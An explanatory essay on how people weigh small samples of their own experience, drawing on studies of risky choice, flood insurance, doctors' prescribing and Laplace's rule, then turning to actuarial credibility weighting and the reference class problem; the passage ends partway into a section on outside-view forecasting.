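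Haleblian and three colleagues later studied more than 5,100 acquisitions by large and medium-sized American companies from 1992 to 2012. In an article for Warwick Business School, they report that companies did best when they made their first acquisitions close together and then left progressively longer gaps. They estimate the gain at $50 million in market value for the average buyer. Earlier research had recommended even spacing. Executives told them that longer gaps gave staff time to absorb each business and write down what had worked.

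The finding is about the order of the gaps between acquisitions as well as their length, although UC Riverside's *Slower Company Acquisition Pace Can Boost Corporate Values* (2025) presents it as a case for slowing down. A company that waits 6, 12 and then 24 months between deals has the same average pace as one that waits 24, 12 and then 6, but the study's results favour the first pattern.

Companies choose when to make acquisitions, so the timing might not be a cause of success. A company that is able to wait may also be choosier about what it buys. Investors' expectations could matter too, because an acquisition after a long gap is more of a surprise, and its announcement may move the share price more even if the deal is no better. Measuring profits in the years after each deal would avoid that problem, but profits also depend on everything else the company did.

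## How do people actually weigh their own few experiences?

When people have only a few experiences to go on, they read too much into the results they have seen and act as if outcomes they have not seen hardly ever happen. Both errors can come from assuming that a small sample is representative. Most small samples contain no rare events, so people tend to prepare too little for them. When a rare event does appear, it makes up a large share of the sample, and people may then overreact.

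### Expecting a small sample to match the whole

Tversky and Kahneman asked people at two psychologists' meetings to imagine an experiment on 20 subjects with a significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. They asked how likely it was that another 10 subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result on a more lenient one-sided test. The median answer was 85%.

The correct figure is a little below 50%. If the true effect is as large as the experiment suggested, results from half as many subjects will average 2.23 × √½, or 1.58, standard errors from zero, which is less than the 1.64 the lenient test requires. The true effect is also likely to be smaller than the experiment suggested, because effects that reach significance in small samples tend to be overestimates.

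Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, ran experiments on coin tosses with money at stake. Participants overestimated how often a short series has equal numbers of heads and tails. In six tosses this happens only 31% of the time. They also underestimated how often a long series comes close to an even split, although 1,000 tosses give between 45% and 55% heads more than 99% of the time. People seem to take too little account of sample size.

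People draw different conclusions from a short streak depending on what they already know. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair may think that tails is due after three heads, which is the gambler's fallacy. A founder who does not know how good a broker is may hear that the broker completed the last three sales and conclude that the broker almost never fails.

Researchers found many of these errors by giving adults written problems. In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig contrast this work with studies of babies, who seem surprisingly good at learning from samples. The contrast raises the question of whether people handle odds differently when they learn them from experience rather than from a written description.

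### Reading the odds and sampling them

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students the same gambles in two forms. Half of them read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, and every press showed one random outcome. They then chose one button for a single draw that counted for real money. The table shows how many chose the gamble over a certain amount, with 25 students behind each percentage:

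| Choice, in points | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

The rare outcome in the 80% gamble is winning nothing. Compared with the readers, the students who had sampled acted as if the rare outcome was less likely in all three choices. Neither group chose the better option every time. The first two gambles are worth 3.2 points on average, so most readers turned down the better option in the first and most samplers turned it down in the second. The third gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so most samplers chose the worse option when they took it.

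Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Most of the brokers with ten sales each would likewise never have seen a buyer withdraw.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same difference could lead doctors and parents to disagree. Parents who look up a common childhood vaccine read that up to one child in 1,000 will have a high fever and about one in 14,000 a seizure. Doctors know these figures too, but few have seen such a case.

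*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap between the choices of people who read the odds and those who learned them by sampling was 9.7 percentage points, far less than the 36 points in the 2004 experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and, on the same measure, almost zero when both were gambles. So the finding applies best to choices like insurance, where people compare a risk with a fixed price.

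Sampling too little was the largest cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of cases. Small samples also made the options look more different than they were. The typical difference in average payoff between options was 40% in people's samples, compared with 19% in the written odds. People may therefore stop early because the choice already looks easy.

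A gap remained in five of six problems even when Wulff and colleagues kept only the choices where people's samples matched the true odds, so unrepresentative samples can't be the only cause. Forgetting may be another. In the 2004 experiment, the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half only 59%. But across the combined studies, recent draws predicted choices better than earlier ones only when people could choose when to stop. Someone who stops as soon as one button looks better will usually have just seen a good result from it, so the last draws would predict the choice even if the person remembered every draw.

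Most research on decisions from experience relies on a simplified task with two options and numerical results, according to Olschewski and colleagues (2023) in *The future of decisions from experience*. Few real decisions look like this task. Field studies can show whether people behave in similar ways when they have more at stake.

### Insurance after a flood

Flood insurance in the United States is a good test of how people weigh their own experience because the price does not depend on whether a home has been flooded. Flood-risk maps are public, and most communities have decades of records. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared communities hit by large floods between 1990 and 2007 with others in the same state and year. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% higher the year after. It then fell steadily, and after nine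 years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pattern repeated when the same community flooded again.

If people remembered every flood, a new one would raise their demand for insurance for years. Suppose two communities have each flooded in five of the last 50 years, and one floods again this year. It has now flooded in six of 51 years, or 11.8%, and the other in five of 51, or 9.8%. If neither floods in the next nine years, these rates fall to 10% and 8.3%. The first community's estimate of its flood risk is still 20% higher than the other's, so its residents should still be buying more insurance.

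The size of the initial rise is harder to judge, because it depends on how strongly people's purchases respond to a change in perceived risk. Gallagher simulated residents who weigh every year since 1958 equally. Their perceived risk generally rose less after a flood, and fell more slowly, than the risk inferred from the insurance figures.

Insurance purchases may fall in the years after a flood even if no resident forgets it. About 5.5% of a typical county's population arrives each year, so at that rate some 40% of residents would be new after nine years, and they may ignore floods that happened before they came. Gallagher found that purchases fell faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which fits this explanation, but a flood's effect on purchases did not differ significantly between counties with many arrivals and counties with few. The data count policies by community,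 so they cannot show whether people who lived through the flood cancelled theirs.

Other people's floods influenced homeowners too. In communities that were not flooded but shared a local television market with one that was, purchases rose by 3.1% in the year of the flood, compared with 7.9% in flooded communities. The increase did not depend on how far away the flood was or on whether the flooded county had a similar history of floods. These homeowners learned from other people's floods without adjusting for how relevant those floods were.

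The rise in insurance may have been a move towards the right amount of cover rather than an overreaction. Most researchers think that too few homeowners have flood cover, so the mistake may be going without it before a flood and dropping it later. But most policies cost 30% to 40% more than the expected damage, so some households may reasonably go without.

Even simulated experience can change what people buy. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions*, Cai and Song (2015) had farmers play games in which they made insurance decisions, and the farmers' purchases of real weather insurance rose by 46%. The games did not change how likely the farmers thought a disaster was, so they seem to have worked in some other way. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also had a strong effect on purchases, and among those who both played the games and were told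 the probability, the information had the larger effect.

### Doctors after one bad outcome

A doctor who sees many patients may still rarely see a given complication. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied doctors in Ontario who treated people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The drug warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The researchers identified doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin, then compared patients each doctor treated before the bleed with similar patients the same doctor treated afterward.

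After a patient taking warfarin had a bleed, the odds that the doctor's patients received the drug were 21% lower. If half had been getting it before, about 44% would get it afterwards, though the true figure could be anywhere from 38% to the original 50%. When a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, the doctor's prescribing did not detectably change. Doctors may feel more responsible for harm from a drug they prescribed than for a stroke that a drug might have prevented.

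One serious bleed gives a doctor little reason to prescribe warfarin less often. Suppose large trials show that three in 100 patients on warfarin have a serious bleed each year. A doctor with 30 such patients should then expect about one bleed a year, so seeing one is no surprise.

The economist Manasvini Singh analysed more than 86,000 births handled by 231 doctors, as AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions* reports. If a vaginal delivery had complications, the doctor was 3.6% more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient. After a caesarean with complications, the doctor was 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery. The records covered 21 years at two academic hospitals, according to Singh's article in The Conversation, *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*.

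Consecutive patients are usually just two people who arrived one after the other, so the first birth gives a doctor little reason to switch delivery methods for the second. The timing also counts against a real lesson, because a doctor who had learned something useful about caesareans would still know it the following week. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, point out that only the most recent birth made a difference, and that its effect was gone if the next came more than 72 hours later.

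More experienced doctors switched more often. Switching had a small harmful effect on patients, including a slightly higher chance that the mother or baby died.

### Why one's own cases count for more

A doctor's own patient may influence the doctor more than a trial patient who is equally good evidence. Field data rarely allow a clean test of this, because people's own cases are often more relevant to them. For example, a founder's earlier company may be better evidence about their next one than a stranger's company, because the same person founded both.

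Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008), in *The tree of experience in the forest of information*, removed that difference. Groups of people played repeated games with a new, randomly assigned partner each round. After every round, all players saw what everyone had done and earned. If 20 people play in pairs, a player's last partner is one of 19 possible next partners, and that partner's behavior is no more useful for predicting the next one's than the behavior of any of the other 18. Players nevertheless gave more weight to what had happened in their own games than to what they had only observed.

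This could help explain why flooded communities bought more insurance than those that saw the flood on television, although a nearby flood is also better evidence of one's own risk than a distant one.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit down on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used the term *hot stove effect* for what happens when people repeat what worked and avoid what did not. Because people stop using an option they underrate, they never correct their opinion of it, as they do with an option they overrate and keep using.

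Suppose 100 companies that often buy other companies try a new method, such as paying part of the price later. The method works half the time. The 50 companies whose first attempt fails drop it, and the other 50 try it once more:

| Results | Companies | Success rate they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, then stopped | 50 | 0% |
| Succeeded, then failed | 25 | 50% |
| Succeeded twice | 25 | 100% |

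The companies' observed success rates average 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. Pooling all the attempts gives the right answer, since 75 of the 150 succeeded. The average is too low because it counts every company equally, even though the unlucky ones made fewer attempts.

Denrell and March showed that this process works against risky and unfamiliar options in particular. An option with widely varying results is more likely to start with a very bad one, and people have no earlier good results with a new option to offset a bad first result. A group could therefore look cautious even if no one in it dislikes risk.

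Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when people use an option less after a bad result instead of giving it up completely. If each of the 100 companies made three more attempts after a first success but one more after a first failure, the success rates they saw would average about 44%, still below the true 50%.

One protection is to change one's mind slowly. In the computer simulations in *Cautious Exploitation*, organisations chose among many options and got unreliable feedback. They did best when they revised their beliefs slowly but nearly always chose the option that currently looked best. A single failure lowered an organisation's opinion of an option but did not make it switch, whereas a run of failures did. Slow revision does not suit problems where one trial is conclusive, as when Edison tested materials for a light bulb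 filament. Denrell and March also warn that people who are slow to abandon good options after bad luck are also slow to abandon bad ones.

### When stopping early is right

Giving up on an unfamiliar option after a bad result can be sensible, because trying it again uses up a chance to do something more reliable. How sensible it is depends on how many chances remain.

Suppose a company has a familiar way of buying businesses that succeeds with a known probability *k*. It also has an untried method, and knows so little about it that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. This uniform prior gives the new method an average success rate of 50%.

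If the company will make only one more purchase, it won't be able to use anything it learns from the new method, so it should try the method only if *k* is below 50%.

With two purchases left, the company can use what it learns from the first to choose the second. Under a uniform prior, the estimated success rate after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimate is two thirds after one success and one third after one failure. The company uses the new method again if it works and goes back to the familiar one if it fails.

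Trying the new method costs *k* − ½ on the first purchase, compared with using the familiar one. Half the time it succeeds, and the company then gains ⅔ − *k* on the second. The two options are equally good when

*k* − ½ = ½ × (⅔ − *k*)

which gives *k* = 5/9, or 55.6%. The company should therefore try the new method even if the familiar one is up to 5.6 percentage points better on average. Working backwards from the last purchase in the same way gives the limits for longer series:

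| Purchases left | Try the new method if the familiar one succeeds less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 63.6% |
| 10 | 69.8% |

Learning is worth less when there are fewer chances left to use it, so it makes sense to experiment early. A coach in a first season has more reason to try an unfamiliar formation than one who is about to retire, and can try it in friendly matches, where little is at stake. A founder who will sell only one company gains nothing from experimenting with the sale, and is better off using whichever method has the best prospects on existing evidence.

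The same calculation can justify behaviour that looks like the hot stove effect. Suppose a company has ten purchases left, its familiar method works 50% of the time, and its first attempt with the new method fails. The best policy is to use the familiar method for all nine remaining purchases. The new method's estimated success rate has fallen to 33%, and with so few purchases left, the expected losses from testing it further outweigh the expected gains from learning whether the failure was bad luck. Some companies will abandon an excellent method this way, but they could not have known that at the time.

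Each company's choice is sensible for that company, but the group experiments too little. A company that considers only its own purchases ignores what another attempt would teach the others.

The argument for giving up also depends on the company having no earlier evidence. Suppose the new method had worked in 12 of 20 similar purchases by other companies. One more failure would lower its success rate from 60% to 57% (12 of 21), still better than the familiar method's 50%. A company that gave up at that point would be overreacting. Similarly, the Ontario doctors had evidence from many other patients when one of their own bled.

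## How much weight should your own results get against the average of others?

The 57% estimate gives a company's one failure with a new method the same weight as each of 20 attempts by other companies. This is right if the method works equally well for everyone. If companies differ in how well they use it, the company's own failure is better evidence about its own chances than any one of the other attempts, and should count for more.

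Actuaries, who calculate insurance premiums, have a formula for this:

estimate = *Z* × own average + (1 − *Z*) × group average

*Z* is the *credibility weight*, a share from 0 to 1. For someone with *n* results of their own,

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the variance within one person's results divided by the variance between people's true averages. A founder who has never sold a company has no results, so *Z* is 0 and only the group average is left. A person's own record gets half the weight when *n* equals *k*, and nearly all of it when *n* is much larger.

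### Where the formula comes from

American insurers faced this problem when they covered employers for injuries to workers. *The Theory of Experience Rating* (Whitney, 1918) uses the example of a machine shop. An insurer that knows nothing else about the shop should charge the average rate for machine shops. But the shop also has its own accident record, which may be a better guide if the shop is large. Whitney pointed out that life insurers do not have this problem, because a customer can die only once and so cannot build up a record of claims.

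Whitney gave the shop's record a weight of *Pn*/(*Pn* + *K*), where *Pn* is the number of accidents the shop would have at the average rate. Suppose *K* is 12, and a small shop that would have four accidents at the average rate has eight. The weight is 4/16, so the insurer should treat the shop as 25% more dangerous than average. A shop ten times as large that has 80 accidents instead of 40 gets a weight of 40/52, and the insurer should treat it as 77% more dangerous. Both shops had twice the expected number of accidents, but luck is a less likely explanation for the large shop's record.

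Whitney assumed that the true dangers of different shops follow a bell curve, and used several approximations. The Swiss actuary Bühlmann (1967), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived the weight without assuming any particular distribution. Call the variance within one person's results *W* and the variance between people's true averages *B*. The person's own average misses their true average by a squared error of *W*/*n*, on average. The group average misses it by *B*. The two errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

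*Z*² × *W*/*n* + (1 − *Z*)² × *B*

This is smallest when *Z* × *W*/*n* equals (1 − *Z*) × *B*, which gives *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *W*/*B*). So *k* is *W*/*B*.

American insurers still adjust employers' premiums in this way. According to IRMI's entry on *experience rating*, they compare an employer's losses with those normally expected in the same class of business and apply the resulting factor to the premium. Several insurance laws and regulations require credibility methods, according to the textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*.

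### A group that succeeds 20% of the time

Suppose founders as a group succeed 20% of the time, and one founder has just succeeded with a first company. The variance of a single yes-or-no result is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Part of this comes from differences between founders, and the rest is variance within each founder's results. If founders' true success rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the variance between founders is 0.07², or 0.0049. The variance within is the remaining 0.1551, so *k* is 0.1551/0.0049, or about 32. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the variance between founders is 0.04 and the variance within is 0.12, so *k* is 3.

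| Standard deviation of true rates | *k* | Estimate after one success | After one failure | After three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 32 | 22% | 19% | 27% |
| 14 points | 7 | 30% | 18% | 44% |
| 20 points | 3 | 40% | 15% | 60% |

Using the formula is the same as adding *k* imaginary cases with the group's success rate to the person's real ones. In the first row, the founder has one real success plus 32 imaginary companies, of which 6.4 succeeded, so the estimate is 7.4 out of 33, or 22%. In the last row there are only three imaginary companies, so the real one makes a much bigger difference.

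The founder's one success is the same in every row, so we can't tell from it which row is right. To find out, we need data on many founders with at least two results each. If founders do not differ, those who succeeded the first time will do no better than the others the second time. The more they differ, the higher the correlation between their first and second results. For yes-or-no outcomes, this correlation equals the credibility weight of a single result. If founders' chances of success have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.25, and a researcher could detect it with about 125 founders who had each started two companies. If the standard deviation is 7 points, the correlation is 0.03, and the researcher would need more than 8,000 such founders.

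Sale prices can deserve even less weight than successes, because a few very large ones add much more variance. In the earlier example, where 19 sales in 20 bring $1 million and one in 20 brings $81 million, the variance is 304. If sellers' true averages have a standard deviation of $1 million, *k* is also about 304. A seller who gets $81 million should raise the estimate of their own average from $5 million to only about $5.25 million.

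Insurers limit how much one huge loss can count. The plan Whitney described left out the part of any catastrophic loss above a certain amount. Bühlmann reported Marcel Derron's calculation of how much credibility improves when the insurer excludes the largest claim.

### The weight that founders' records imply

The study of venture-backed founders lets us calculate the weight from success rates. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010) summarises the study using figures from an earlier draft, in which the success rate was 18% for first-time founders, 30% for those who had succeeded before and 20% for those who had failed. One success therefore moved the estimate 12 of the 82 points between 18% and 100%, a weight of about 0.15. With the same weight, one failure should lower the estimate to 0.85 × 18%, or 15%, but the observed rate was 20%.

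The published success rates of 20.9% for first-time founders and 30.3% for founders with a previous success imply a weight of 0.12 on a founder's own result. If skill never changed, that weight would give a success rate of 18.4% after a failure, but the observed rate was 21.8%. Gompers and colleagues also ran the analysis by company instead of by founder, and those results imply a weight of 0.16 and a success rate of 14% after a failure, compared with 21% observed.

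The formula assumes that each founder's true rate never changes and that founders who return are typical of those with the same record. The high rate after a failure could mean that one of these assumptions is wrong, since failed founders may have learned something or investors may have backed only the more promising ones. It could also be chance, since the gap in the published figures is only about one and a half standard errors.

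Another approach is to compare returning founders only with each other. After a single yes-or-no result, the estimates for a founder who succeeded and one who failed differ by exactly *Z*. The published gap of 8.5 points therefore implies a weight of 0.085, with a group average of 23.8%. This version matches both observed rates, but two adjustable numbers can match almost any two rates. The choice between the versions matters little for a founder with a good record. After two successes, the estimate is 38% using the weight based on first-timers and 36% using the weight based on returning founders.

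### When true rates drift

Sports leagues allow a better test of whether true rates stay constant, because the same teams play every year. In *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, the actuary Howard Mahler used the records of 16 American baseball teams from 1901 to 1960. Each team played about 9,000 games. If the teams had been equally good, about 95% would have lost between 49% and 51% of their games. Only three of the 16 did, so some teams really were better than others.

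The teams' quality also changed over time. The correlation between a team's results in consecutive seasons was about 0.64, compared with 0.29 for seasons five years apart and about 0.1 for seasons ten years apart, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If each team's true rate had stayed the same, the correlation would not have depended on the gap between seasons. The correlation rose again for seasons 15 to 20 years apart, and Mahler had no explanation for this.

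With a correlation of 0.64 between consecutive seasons, last season's record should get a weight of 0.64 if it is the only evidence. A team that lost 60% of its games last season should expect to lose about 56% next season. For a five-season average, the formula for constant rates gives a weight of 0.90, but Mahler's correlations imply that the best weight is 0.72. Even with that weight, the five-season average explains only about 32% of the variation in next season's results, compared with 41% for last season alone.

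Older seasons help a little if they get less weight. The best combination of two seasons gives a weight of 0.54 to the last one, 0.16 to the one before and 0.30 to the league average, and explains 43% of the variation. Mahler likewise concluded that insurers may gain very little from adding more years of data when risks change.

Suppose World Cup finalists' true chances of winning have a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, which makes *k* 24. The estimate for Spain, which won both its finals, would then rise to 54%, and the estimate for the Netherlands, which lost all three, would fall to 44%. Even these adjustments are probably too large, because they combine results from different decades as if the same team had played each time.

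### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the rule that the company with the untried method used when every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, this *rule of succession* estimates the success rate as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It is the credibility formula with a group average of one half and a *k* of 2. Rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12. A yes-or-no result with an average of one half has a total variance of 1/4, which leaves 1/6 within each person's results, and *k* is 1/6 divided by 1/12. A *k* of 2 amounts to adding two imaginary cases, one success and one failure. The Jeffreys prior, which gave the lower estimate for a method with ten cases and no failures, adds half of each, so its *k* is 1.

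The rule is a poor choice for anyone who knows something about the group. It gives a founder a 67% chance of succeeding next time after one success and a 33% chance after one failure, while the published rates for venture-backed founders were about 30% and 22%. The rule assumes that founders who always succeed are as common as founders who succeed a fifth of the time.

To estimate their chance of success from one yes-or-no result, a person needs only the group's average and how much its members differ. With two or more results, the shape of the distribution matters too. Suppose 10% of founders have a 65% chance of success and the other 90% have a 15% chance. The average is 20% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so *k* is about 6. After one success, Bühlmann's formula correctly gives 31%. After two successes it gives 40%, but the true figure is 49%, because a strong founder is 19 times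 as likely as an ordinary one to succeed twice. After one success and one failure, it gives 27%, but the true figure is 23%. The formula gives the best estimate that changes in a straight line with a person's average, but the best estimate for a group like this one doesn't follow a straight line.

### Predicting from a single observation

When the observation is an amount or a length of time, the shape of the distribution of past cases matters even if you have only one case of your own. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, studied questions such as how much money a film will make in total if it has made $40 million so far. They assumed the observer is equally likely to come across the film at any point in its run. The best guess then depends on how the totals of past films are distributed.

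For example, a founder in talks with a buyer may want to know how long the talks will last in total. The table shows the best guess for three possible distributions of past talks. The nine-month average, the multiple of 1.5 and the three extra months are made up.

| Distribution of totals | Real examples | Guess after 4 months of talks | Guess after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, averaging 9 months | Human life spans, film running times | About 9 months | Just over 12 months |
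| Power law | Film takings, poem lengths | 6 months (1.5 times as long) | 18 months |
| Erlang distribution, with a peak and a fading tail | Pharaohs' reigns, years in the US House of Representatives | 7 months (3 more) | 15 months |

When totals follow a bell curve, an early guess comes almost entirely from the group average, but when they follow a power law, the best guess is always the same multiple of the amount so far. Under a power law, then, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Given an observed amount *t*, the probability that the total exceeds *x* is (*t*/*x*) raised to a power γ, and setting this to one half gives a best guess of 2^(1/γ) × *t*. For films the multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has made $40 million should make about $60 million in total.

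Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 students questions of this kind. The students' typical answers were indistinguishable from the best guesses for life spans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in Congress. For the reigns of pharaohs, they added a roughly constant number of years, which is right for that distribution, but their guesses were too high. Another group, asked how long a typical reign lasted, gave a median answer of 30 years, well above the true average. For a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years, the best guess based on historical records is about 17 years in total, but someone who believed that reigns typically lasted 30 years should guess about 23.

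Good typical answers do not show that each student knew the distributions well. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in another paper titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, simulated people who each remembered only two examples. Each simulated person discarded any example smaller than the observed amount and guessed the smaller of those left. If none was left, the person guessed 30% more than the observed amount. In six of eight categories, the median guesses were closer to the students' answers than Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model was. The method did badly for a 96-year-old man, predicting that he would live to 125, because few simulated people remembered anyone older than 96.

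The two explanations predict similar group answers, and each student answered only one question per category, so the data can't show how well any one student would have answered a range of questions. But if Mozer and colleagues are right, a founder should trust the median of several people's guesses more than their own guess.

### When *k* is itself a guess

The formula requires *k*, which someone with too little data to know their own success rate will rarely know either. Whitney admitted that "in practice K must be determined by judgment", and Bühlmann wrote that the problem of estimating the two variances from data had not yet been tackled. Actuaries have since developed methods for estimating them, and the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* covers several. These methods still need many people with repeated results. For example, if 50 founders have each started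 two companies and the correlation between their two results is 0.1, its standard error is about 0.14. The data are then compatible with a *k* of less than 2, and also with founders who do not differ at all.

Moderate errors in *k* do little harm, however. Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, calculated that using a *k* that is wrong by a factor of *T* raises the variance of the estimate's error by at most (*T* − 1)²/(4*T*). If *k* is twice or half what it should be, the increase is at most 13%, and the weight is wrong by at most 17 percentage points. But using a *k* of 3 when the true value is 32, or the reverse, can more than triple the error variance.

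Refusing to choose a *k* does not avoid the problem. People who go only by their own record are in effect using a *k* of zero, and people who ignore it are using an infinite one. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, after a single result in a group that succeeds 20% of the time:

| Standard deviation of true rates | Own result only | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 32 | Group average only |
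|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 39.4 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 20 points | 34.6 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 |

Relying only on your own result is by far the worst choice in both rows. Ignoring it loses at most 2.7 points, and a compromise of *k* = 10 is within about one point of the best choice in either row. If you have one result and are unsure of *k*, a fairly high value is therefore the better choice.

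Your guess at *k* matters more with ten results. If true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, using a *k* of 32 instead of 3 raises the typical error from about 10 points to 15. But a record of ten can be extreme enough to be evidence against a high *k*. If the standard deviation were only 7 points, as a *k* of 32 implies, even a founder two standard deviations above the average would have nine or more successes in fewer than one in 2,000 records of ten.

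## Which other cases are similar enough to count?

The credibility formula divides the weight between your own results and a group average, but someone has to choose the group. A founder could compare a planned sale with all company sales, sales of software companies, or the few sales of software companies of the same size in the same city. The average for all sales is steady but may have little to do with the founder's company. Narrowing the group makes the average more relevant, but the narrowest group has so few sales that luck may dominate its average.

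### When a different group is still the better guide

Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The average of your own *n* independent cases then misses your true rate by a squared error of σ²/*n*, on average. A very large outside group has almost no error from luck, but its true rate differs from yours by some distance *d*, so its squared error is *d*². The group is the better guide when *d*² is less than σ²/*n*, or

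*d* < σ/√*n*

If your true success rate is 20%, σ is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. With one case of your own, the group average is a better estimate than your own record if the group's true rate is within 40 percentage points of yours. With four cases, the limit is 20 points, so even the average of a group that never succeeds would be as good an estimate as your own record. With a hundred cases, the limit is 4 points.

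If the outside group has only *m* cases, chance variation among them adds about σ²/*m* to the group's squared error. With four cases of your own and ten outside ones, the limit falls from 20 points to about 15.

Someone choosing between groups can add up the two kinds of error in the same way. Suppose a founder's sale has about a 50% chance of going through, and the groups differ from it by the made-up amounts below:

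| Group | Sales | Difference in true rate | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company sales | 10,000 | 12 points | 0.5 points | 12.0 points |
| Software companies | 200 | 6 points | 3.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Software companies of the same size and city | 15 | 2 points | 12.9 points | 13.1 points |

The middle group is the best guide, and the group most like the founder's company is the worst.

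In practice, nobody knows *d*. You can estimate it by subtracting the group's rate from your own average, but this estimate has a standard error of σ/√*n*, which is the limit in the test. So when the group is at the limit, your own record will typically show a difference of only about one standard error, which is weak evidence. It is better to judge *d* by how much similar people or groups usually differ from each other.

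Rearranging the test shows that a large group has the same squared error as σ²/*d*² of your own cases. If the chance of success is about 50% and the group is typically 10 points off, it is worth 25 of your own cases, whether it contains a thousand cases or a million. It is worth 100 if it is typically 5 points off, and about 6 if it is 20 points off.

### Why no group is the right one

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. He then asked whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Both statistics could be true, but they suggest opposite answers. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the *reference class problem*.

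Figures for English people with tuberculosis would settle Venn's example, but that group can also be divided by age, wealth, and so on, and each division can change the rate. The narrowest group contains only the man himself, so it has no record of what happens to people like him in Madeira. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. This is sensible, but deciding which statistics are reliable enough means trading relevance against noise, and two equally narrow groups can still have different rates.

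Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that the problem of choosing comparison cases affects people whether they define probability as a frequency within a group, a degree of belief, a physical tendency or a logical relation. Defining probability as a degree of belief does not solve the problem, because people still need to know which facts should shape the belief, and different comparisons support different beliefs. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point in a debate about individual cases.

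Hájek's solution is that a case has no single probability, only a probability given some description of it, so asking for its one true group is a mistake. But Hájek concedes that people still face the problem of choosing a description to act on. The squared-error test gives a practical answer to that problem by choosing the group likely to predict best. That depends on how many cases each group contains as well as how similar they are, so two people can reasonably use different groups for the same event.

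The racehorse Big Brown shows how much the choice of comparison cases can matter. In 2008 it had won the first two races of the American Triple Crown, and the betting odds gave it a 77% chance of winning the third. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Why We Make Bad Decisions* (2010), about 40% of horses in that position over the previous 130 years had succeeded. In *The Outside View*, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin split the record at 1950. Nearly 90% of the horses before then had succeeded, but only three of the 20 after it had (15%). Mauboussin suggested that better breeding and larger fields had made the feat harder.

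Big Brown finished last. A loss was 3.7 times as likely with a 15% chance of winning as with a 77% chance, but only 1.4 times as likely as with a 40% chance, so this result is weak evidence about which historical group was better. Of the next three horses to try to complete the Triple Crown, in 2014, 2015 and 2018, two succeeded. If the true rate were 15%, two or more of the three would succeed only about 6% of the time. The narrower group's rate may therefore have been too low, although three races are also weak evidence.

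Deciding which cases to group together is also a problem in large datasets. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes a study that compared brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without at 15,443 locations. A difference counted as significant only if it stood out from those at the other locations in the analysis. Analysing all the locations together gave 198 significant differences, while analysing the front and back halves of the brain separately gave 281 in the front and none in the back. The line between front and back was arbitrary, and Efron did not say which analysis was correct.

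### Forecasting from a reference class

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the *inside view*, in which forecasters use the details of a plan to imagine how it will unfold, from the *outside view*, in which they look at how similar plans turned out. Kahneman had once worked with a team writing a school curriculum, whose members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months but finished after eight years. Just after they made their estimates, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years.

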